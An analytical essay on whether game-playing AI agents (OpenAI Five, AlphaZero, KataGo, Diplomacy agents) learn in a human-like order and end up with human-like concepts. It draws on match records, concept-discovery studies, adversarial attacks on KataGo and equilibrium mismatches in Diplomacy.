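| Date | Opponents | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI employees and audience members | 15, 21, 24, 32 | None |
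| 5 August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05% | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 39, 49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | None | 46, 52 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 32, 48, 49 | None |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26, 28 | None |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 28, 32 | None |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 21, 38 | None |

Up to the end of August, OpenAI Five lost every game that lasted longer than 32 minutes. In October it won two that lasted about 48 minutes. It had probably become better at long games, although its October opponent, Team Lithium, may have been weaker. Winning a long game also doesn't prove that the agent had been behind.

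### What OpenAI encouraged

OpenAI Five learned to farm, then to have its heroes help each other, then to fight as a team, and finally to judge when a fight was worth having. This order looks like a human player's progress, although OpenAI's choices encouraged several of the steps.

Farming earned a reward directly, and staying in a lane effectively did too, because OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving before some point in the game. In the reward that Berner and colleagues list, the penalty for spending 33 seconds in the wrong lane early in a game was about as large as the reward for winning. OpenAI added this rule because the agents had developed a tendency to move as a group of five in a single lane. The agent in the June post already trained under the rule, so its heroes spread out first and grouped together later in a setup that penalised the opposite.

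Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without lane assignments and found that it became strong about as quickly, so the assignments may have been unnecessary. However, they measured only its overall strength and did not report where its heroes went.

OpenAI also changed the reward during training. In the run before June 2018, it raised team spirit from 0 to 1 and lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. This gave the agent something like a curriculum, with reason to pursue individual, short-term gains first and shared, long-term ones later. In small experiments, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at the very beginning, but those with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. That suggests individual skills are a useful foundation for teamwork in Dota 2.

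The courier rules may also explain why the agent favored large fights early on. In the matches of early August, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a normal team then shared one courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style to the extra couriers, which kept bringing healing items so that the heroes never had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single courier in mid-August, and the agent improved in long games soon afterwards, so it may have learned patience partly because the new rule made constant attack less rewarding.

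An experiment without the shaped reward gives some idea of the order in which the agent would have learned on its own. Berner and colleagues trained a small agent only on wins and losses. It learned much more slowly but consistently beat a scripted program that could defeat human beginners. After watching its games, they judged that it played less effectively near the start of a game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This is close to the reverse of the main sequence, in which farming came before team fights. Late fights affect the result more directly than early farming does, so an agent that learns only from results might well master them first. However, the evidence is one small run and an informal impression.

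Reward alone was not enough for the agents to learn some skills. One was killing Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place on the map. Early agents always lost when they approached him, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. Berner and colleagues solved this by giving Roshan random health in training, so that even weak agents sometimes killed him. The timing of a skill could therefore depend on when the researchers made it learnable.

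The agents did learn some techniques without a specific incentive. One was creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to an earlier one-against-one agent. Later, a researcher left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and when he returned, it had learned creep blocking without any such reward.

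The order in which OpenAI added features also mattered. After the main run, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, with the final rules and items from the start. One item, the Divine Rapier, made Rerun play worse, although the original agent had coped with it. The rapier drops when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect the original agent coped because it met the rapier only after team spirit had reached 1, when a hero's reward no longer depended on which teammate held the item.

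Rerun would be a better agent than OpenAI Five for studying learning order, because the game did not change while Rerun trained. It also beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. But Berner and colleagues report only its strength and its predictions of who would win, not the order in which its behaviour changed. Less than a tenth of the way through training, Rerun could roughly predict which situations led to a win. Berner and colleagues compare this to inexperienced spectators, who can often see which team is ahead, but they did not test any spectators.

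### Players of different ranks

OpenAI Five improved quickly relative to human players, whom Dota 2 ranks by matchmaking rating. In mid-May 2018 it was evenly matched with a team of OpenAI employees at the 46th percentile. Three weeks later it beat a team whose members ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles but had never played together. These results show how strong the agent was, but not whether it had the same skills as people at each rank.

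The best available comparison concerns movement. *Skill-Based Differences in Spatio-Temporal Team Behavior in Defence of The Ancients 2* (2016) analysed recordings of 196 matches from four skill tiers. Professional teams kept their heroes closer together than amateur teams did and moved more often between areas of the map. OpenAI Five appears to have changed in the same direction when it began to move heroes between lanes and then to attack as a group. But before OpenAI introduced lane assignments, its agents had also kept all five heroes together, and they played badly at that stage. Teammates may stay close because they coordinate well or because they have not learned to use the rest of the map, so researchers would have to measure both distance and movement at each checkpoint to tell which.

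Other evidence about ranks is harder to apply to an agent. *Game Play Differences by Expertise Level in Dota 2* (Castaneda, Sidhu and colleagues, 2016) found that experts were better able to reflect on abstract ideas about the game. It found no difference between experts and novices in how much they focused on themselves or their team. If that holds generally, OpenAI's move from individual to shared rewards during training has no clear counterpart in how people improve.

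PC Gamer's *Learn to (out)play* describes a different change. Weaker players tend to start a game with a plan of their own, while stronger ones increasingly plan around their opponents. For example, the hero Undying wins much more often in one skill bracket than in the one below, because the better players know which partner and lane suit him. He wins less often in the highest bracket, where opponents prepare for him. The agent also takes its opponent into account when it avoids fights while behind, but this is a much simpler adjustment than preparing for a particular hero.

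The clearest mismatch with human ranks is in last-hitting, or striking the final blow on a creep to collect its gold. The professional commentator Blitz watched the agent's test matches in June 2018 and estimated that its last-hitting was about as good as the median player's. But the agent also repeatedly gave up its own side's safest lane to control the enemy's. Blitz said he had learned this strategy only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. A human player at that level would almost certainly be far better than average at last-hitting. The agent had learned an advanced strategy before it mastered a basic skill, much as AlphaGo Zero learned openings before ladders.

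### Changes in professional strategy

According to OpenAI, professionals had begun using the safe-lane strategy only in the few years before 2018, and it had become the prevailing tactic. The agent found it within months of training, so it had learned a recent development in human play while it was still weak at last-hitting.

Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019), written after the match against OG, argues that the agent mostly converged on the strategies that people had developed over 15 years of playing the original Dota and Dota 2. For example, the agent usually sent one hero to the middle lane and two or three to each side lane. But this compares the finished agent with the players of 2019, so it doesn't show whether the agent and people learned these strategies in the same order.

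One of the agent's habits matches professional play from 2015 better than play from 2019. Its heroes kept moving between lanes to ambush opponents, whereas professionals in 2019 mostly stayed in their lanes in the early game. Dotabuff's writer compares the agent's movement with that of the Chinese team CDEC, which finished second at the 2015 world championship with a similar approach. The agent's choice of lanes, however, matches a later period.

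Updates to the game, called patches, make such dating unreliable, because a new strategy may reflect new knowledge, new rules or both. Suppose a patch halves the gold that heroes earn from creeps, and teams start fighting earlier. Their matches would look as if the teams had discovered that early fights were valuable, when the patch had only just made them so. In chess, by contrast, the Berlin defence was as good in 1950 as it was in 2000, so its revival reflects a change in what players knew or preferred.

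The game also changed while the agent was training. OpenAI moved it to version 7.19 in August 2018, to version 7.20, which changed the map, in December, and to version 7.21 in April 2019. The agent never played under the rules of 2013 or 2015, so it had no chance to repeat the strategies that suited those rules. To compare an agent's progress with that of professionals, researchers would need to train it on one old version and look only at what professionals discovered while that version was current. The game was updated about every two weeks, so few versions stayed current for long.

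Professionals had also begun to learn from OpenAI's agents. Dozens of them practised against the earlier one-against-one agent after it beat several top players in August 2017, and Blitz said it had changed how people thought about one-against-one play. Later agreement between people and agents may therefore come from people copying the agents, as it may in chess since strong engines appeared.

### Habits that people don't share

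In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Irpan (2019) points out in *OpenAI Finals* that OG was only about 11th in one world ranking at the time, though he doubts that this matters much. The agent then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and the agent won 99.0% of the rest.

Although OpenAI Five was a strong player, it still played differently from people. Berner and colleagues report that it moved heroes around the map more often, attacked with badly wounded heroes when people would retreat, and used up items and powerful abilities sooner. It also spread gold and experience more evenly across the team, and Blitz compared it to "five selfless players". It had begun to favour its strongest heroes during training, as people do, but Dotabuff's writer found the differences between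 its heroes much smaller than on professional teams.

It is easiest to tell when OpenAI Five developed its buyback habit. A buyback lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, and the agent bought heroes back early and often, even when there seemed to be no need. A script made this decision until 14 December 2018, so the agent developed the habit in its last four months of training. It had already beaten a professional team by then, whereas people make their own buyback decisions from their first games.

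These habits don't necessarily mean that the agent understood the game better or worse than people. At every step, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, including each visible hero's exact health, and it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. Attacking with a nearly dead hero can be a good choice if the player knows exactly how much damage is coming but a bad one if the player has to guess. People and the agent might therefore settle on different strategies even if they learned in the same way.

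The agents' weaknesses were sometimes unlike those of people too. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the one-against-one agent, which had just beaten some of the world's best players, lost to visitors at an event who lured dozens of creeps into chasing them around the map until the agent's tower fell. OpenAI Five may also have had weaknesses that opponents could exploit repeatedly, since GamesBeat reports that one team beat it ten times during the public matches. According to GamesBeat, OpenAI still wanted to find out how much the agent relied on large-scale decisions and how much on opportunistic plays. If it relied mainly on opportunism, some of the stages that look like new strategies may have been by-products of better fighting.

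Researchers have since trained agents for other multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) games. One example is the agent described in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020). It is unclear whether anyone has compared the learning order of that agent or any later team-game agent with human ranks or the history of professional play.

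## Does a human-like learning order lead to human-like final concepts?

OpenAI Five progressed from farming to teamwork in roughly the same order as people, but it ended up with habits that people don't share. A learning order might predict how strong a player becomes or which concepts it ends up using, and the evidence for these two claims differs.

A human-like learning order is a poor predictor of playing strength. Nearly everyone who takes chess or Go lessons learns in roughly this order, and most remain amateurs. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than people do and became stronger than any person. ELF OpenGo beat top professionals without mastering ladders.

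The claim about concepts is harder to test because two players can choose the same move for different reasons. A fully trained agent might count as having human-like concepts if a probe can read those concepts from its network, if it agrees with strong human players about unusual positions, or if it makes the mistakes people make. The same agent can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Four combinations of order and outcome

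| | Human-like final concepts | Final concepts or errors that people don't share |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly human order | AlphaZero in chess, judged by the human concepts that probes find in its network | AlphaZero in chess, judged by ideas that world champions miss |
| Different order | No known case for a whole player | ELF OpenGo, which never mastered ladders and misjudges circular groups |

AlphaZero's final concepts are only partly human-like. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in its network, but it also finds plans that the best human players overlook. It is also uncertain whether its learning order counts as human-like, because the only known similarities are that it learns material first and threats before space.

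AlphaZero learned piece values late but ended up with values near the conventional ones, so for this one concept it comes close to filling the table's empty cell. KataGo is not in the table because its ladder inputs hide the clearest known difference between the order in which people learn and the order in which Go programs do.

### Concepts from late in AlphaZero's training

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

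Instead of probing for named concepts, the researchers started from AlphaZero's choices. They ran its search on a position and compared the line of play it preferred with a worse line from the same search. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. A concept is then a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

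The concept must score at least as high along the better line as along the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, leaves most of them at zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful solution also needs some gap between the two scores. If there were only two activations, with values 3 and 1 in the better line and 1 and 1 in the worse one, only the first would get any weight, because only it differs between the lines. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

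The researchers compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games to decide where in the network to look. For each set, they counted how many independent directions the network's activations covered, as a rough measure of how many concepts the set contained. In the last of the main layers, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. The counts for the board inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so the gap doesn't simply reflect more varied positions. However, the network trained on AlphaZero's own games and might represent such games in more detail for that reason alone.

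The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero from its training history that differed by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. They searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' policies ranked different moves first, and looked for concepts in those positions. This favours concepts that emerge late in training.

Schut and colleagues then checked that another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used the latest checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The student trained on some of the examples and took a test on the rest. In the results they present, the student was the checkpoint from 16,000 training steps. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it did as well on the test as it would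 have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less.

At 16,000 steps, the AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied had only a crude sense of material, but in this experiment a student checkpoint from that stage could learn to find moves that normally come much later. The late concepts therefore didn't depend on everything that AlphaZero usually learns before them. However, the experiment measured only whether the student chose the same moves, so the student may have learned less than the full concept.

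As a last filter, the researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so a concept that AlphaZero learns late isn't necessarily new to people. To find out whether late concepts are new more often than early ones, researchers would have to apply the same filter to concepts from early checkpoints.

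### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
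| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement.

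The study is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so nobody can separate a concept's difficulty from the player's skill.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred another move, then kept the concepts that fitted human games worst. So the low scores before study also don't show how differently AlphaZero and people play in general. A grandmaster might agree with AlphaZero far more often in ordinary positions.

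The solutions illustrate the differences. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, the weakness let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and White kept developing pieces instead of attacking at once. In another puzzle, most players would press an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moved its pieces to the other side of the board. One grandmaster called a plan from the puzzles "not natural".

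Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do. If so, it ended up valuing material differently even though it learned about it first, as people do. They speculate that people have stronger prior ideas about which concepts apply in a position. They also point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero trains to play as well as possible.

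### Circular groups in Go

AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts make it stronger, but superhuman Go programs also have an unfamiliar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

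The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often doesn't change until one move before the capture.

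| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 |

More search helps KataGo but does not eliminate its mistakes. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

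The adversary is a weak Go player. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, on a public server and lost to a researcher who was also a novice. Another researcher, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played for only a few months might find the moves that save the ring.

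Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, and people have since used the attack to beat both.

Another test suggests that the ring itself causes the error. The researchers changed the colour of one stone in a real position, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, although a strong human player would see that nothing important had changed.

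KataGo therefore has something like the human concept of a safe group, but its concept differs from the human one on rings. Rings are rare in normal games, so a probe trained and tested on normal games could detect the concept without revealing this difference. The evidence that AlphaZero's chess concepts are human-like has the same general limit.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. David Wu chose the positions by hand and included pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new network that used search. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that network running 4,096 simulations per move.

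*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds. A new version of the adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's network from December 2023, again with 4,096 simulations. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 simulations. This adversary used a larger, more oblong ring. People can easily handle the shapes in all these attacks.

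The repairs did make the attacks harder to find. Attacks beat the repaired networks less reliably than the original adversary had beaten an unrepaired one, and Wang and colleagues found that each improvement took much more computation. Still, a person who understands one ring can usually deal with a larger one, whereas KataGo's extra training didn't transfer that well. It seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring instead of the rule that applies to all of them.

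### Whether learning order could have predicted the flaw

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against older KataGo checkpoints playing without search. An adversary that could beat the latest version also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

The early checkpoint probably didn't judge the danger any better than later ones. The team's Go expert studied sample games, including some with a related attack on large groups that weren't always rings. When the early checkpoint was far ahead, it often made defensive moves whether or not it needed them, and some happened to save the group. The expert compared this to human beginners, who defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. KataGo's later checkpoints made fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which exposed the misjudgement that the early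 checkpoint's beginner-like play had hidden.

People can read both ladders and rings by applying a simple rule repeatedly across the board, so when a program learned ladders late, that might have suggested it would also have trouble with other tasks of this kind. But this is hindsight, and learning ladders late would have been an equally good reason to expect many flaws that nobody has found.

A more direct test would have measured how well the network could count liberties at every checkpoint. The early checkpoints had trouble with this in a variety of positions. If the test had included rings, it might have shown that the network improved on ordinary groups but not on rings. Go teachers have no reason to give rings a separate lesson, because a pupil who can count the liberties of one group can count those of any other. A list of skills taken from the human syllabus would therefore have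 left out the relevant skill, counting the liberties of rings.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, understanding the rules perfectly doesn't determine how to play. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and all give orders to their units at the same time. A unit can attack, or it can support another unit's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches that unit's order. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

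Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy, and they can win only if one attacks and the other supports it. A group of players could adopt the rule that the northern unit attacks, or the rule that the southern unit does. Both rules work equally well, but a newcomer who follows the rule the group didn't adopt will fail every time. Each rule is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to break it.

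Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. An earlier agent, SearchBot, learned from human games. The researchers placed single agents in games with six copies of another agent, where an agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3% on average.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
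| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% when outnumbered by the other, as did the two runs of DORA against each other. If one agent were simply stronger, it should have scored above 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the agents probably reached different equilibria. Starting from human games produced an agent that did very well among human-like players and badly among DORAs.

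These experiments measured DORA's results, not the order in which it learned, so DORA can't be placed in the table of four combinations. But they suggest how the same learning order could lead to different outcomes. Both runs could learn to attack, then to support, then to form alliances, and still settle on incompatible conventions.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that in two-player games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a sound self-play method converges on play that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is balanced. In a game that also involves cooperation, even unlimited computation doesn't guarantee that a self-play agent will play well with people. For example, if the players could talk, an agent trained only by self-play would almost certainly not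 learn English.

That guarantee applies to ideal self-play, and the attacks on KataGo show how far a real agent can fall short. DORA has the same problem in a two-player version of Diplomacy. It scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, but an agent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

### Shared steps and shared solutions

A human-like learning order may lead to human-like final concepts because later concepts build on earlier ones. For example, a player can't judge whether a sacrifice is sound without some idea of what the pieces are worth. If two learners acquire the same concepts in the same order, they have the same concepts to build on at every step, so they are more likely to form the next one in the same way. Piaget and García similarly claim that each stage reorganises what the previous one achieved.

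Learning order could also predict an agent's final concepts without causing them. An agent that finds the same things easy as people do may have similar biases, and those biases would also affect which solutions it prefers later. If so, teaching an agent in the human order would not make its final concepts more human, because its biases would stay the same.

A human-like learning order may not lead to human-like concepts, because prerequisites limit when a learner can acquire a concept but don't determine how the concept works. KataGo can count liberties, capture stones and keep groups alive in almost all positions, but it still misjudges groups that form a ring. The learning route and the final result can also vary independently. AlphaZero and human beginners reach similar piece values by different routes, while AlphaZero runs that seem to develop chess concepts in much the same way settled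 on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

A network may also use human-like concepts only as an intermediate step. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* studies a chess network whose early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50% to 65% in deeper layers. These figures compare layers rather than stages of training, but they suggest that a network can turn human-like concepts into less familiar ones.

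There is also no human learning order to compare an agent with once it has passed the best human players, so even a perfect match before that point would not show how the agent develops afterward. Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints covers only the first eighth of AlphaZero's training, whereas Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for concepts that emerge late.

These arguments may each hold for different concepts. Where the game strongly favours one answer, as it probably does for the rough values of the pieces, learners should end up agreeing whatever order they learned in. Learning order can have more effect on the final concepts where several answers are equally good or a wrong answer rarely loses a game, but so can chance.

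### A study with enough agents

Too few systems have both a known learning order and well-studied final concepts to establish a correlation. Suppose two of four agents learned in a human-like order, and those two also had more human-like final concepts than the others. Chance alone would produce this result one time in six. If each agent's order and final concepts were scored numerically, the correlation across the four agents would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

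The existing systems are also not independent, because AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero use nearly the same algorithm. The cases that look most human come from chess and the least human come from Go, so the game could explain how human-like both the learning order and the final concepts are.

A better study would train many agents on one game, varying their network design, amount of search and starting positions. About 30 agents would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 would give the same chance for a correlation of 0.3. Small boards would reduce the compute needed, but Wang and colleagues found that their adversary built rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12, so a 13-by-13 board would be a sensible choice.

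For each agent, the researchers would calculate Kendall's τ between its learning order and a measured human order, using only free pairs. They would then compare the finished agents at equal strength, with tests that were not used to measure the order. One test could use positions that most amateurs judge correctly, including rings. Another could give an adversary a fixed amount of computation to find each agent's weaknesses, then ask human players whether they would fall for the same tricks.

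A correlation would not show whether the order caused the outcome. Researchers could randomly assign some agents to an early curriculum that makes them learn ladders before openings, then remove the curriculum and train all the agents on ordinary self-play until they were equally strong. If the agents that had learned ladders early judged rings better than the rest, their order of learning would have had a lasting effect. If the groups ended up alike, any correlation among agents outside the experiment would more likely come from their networks, search or data.
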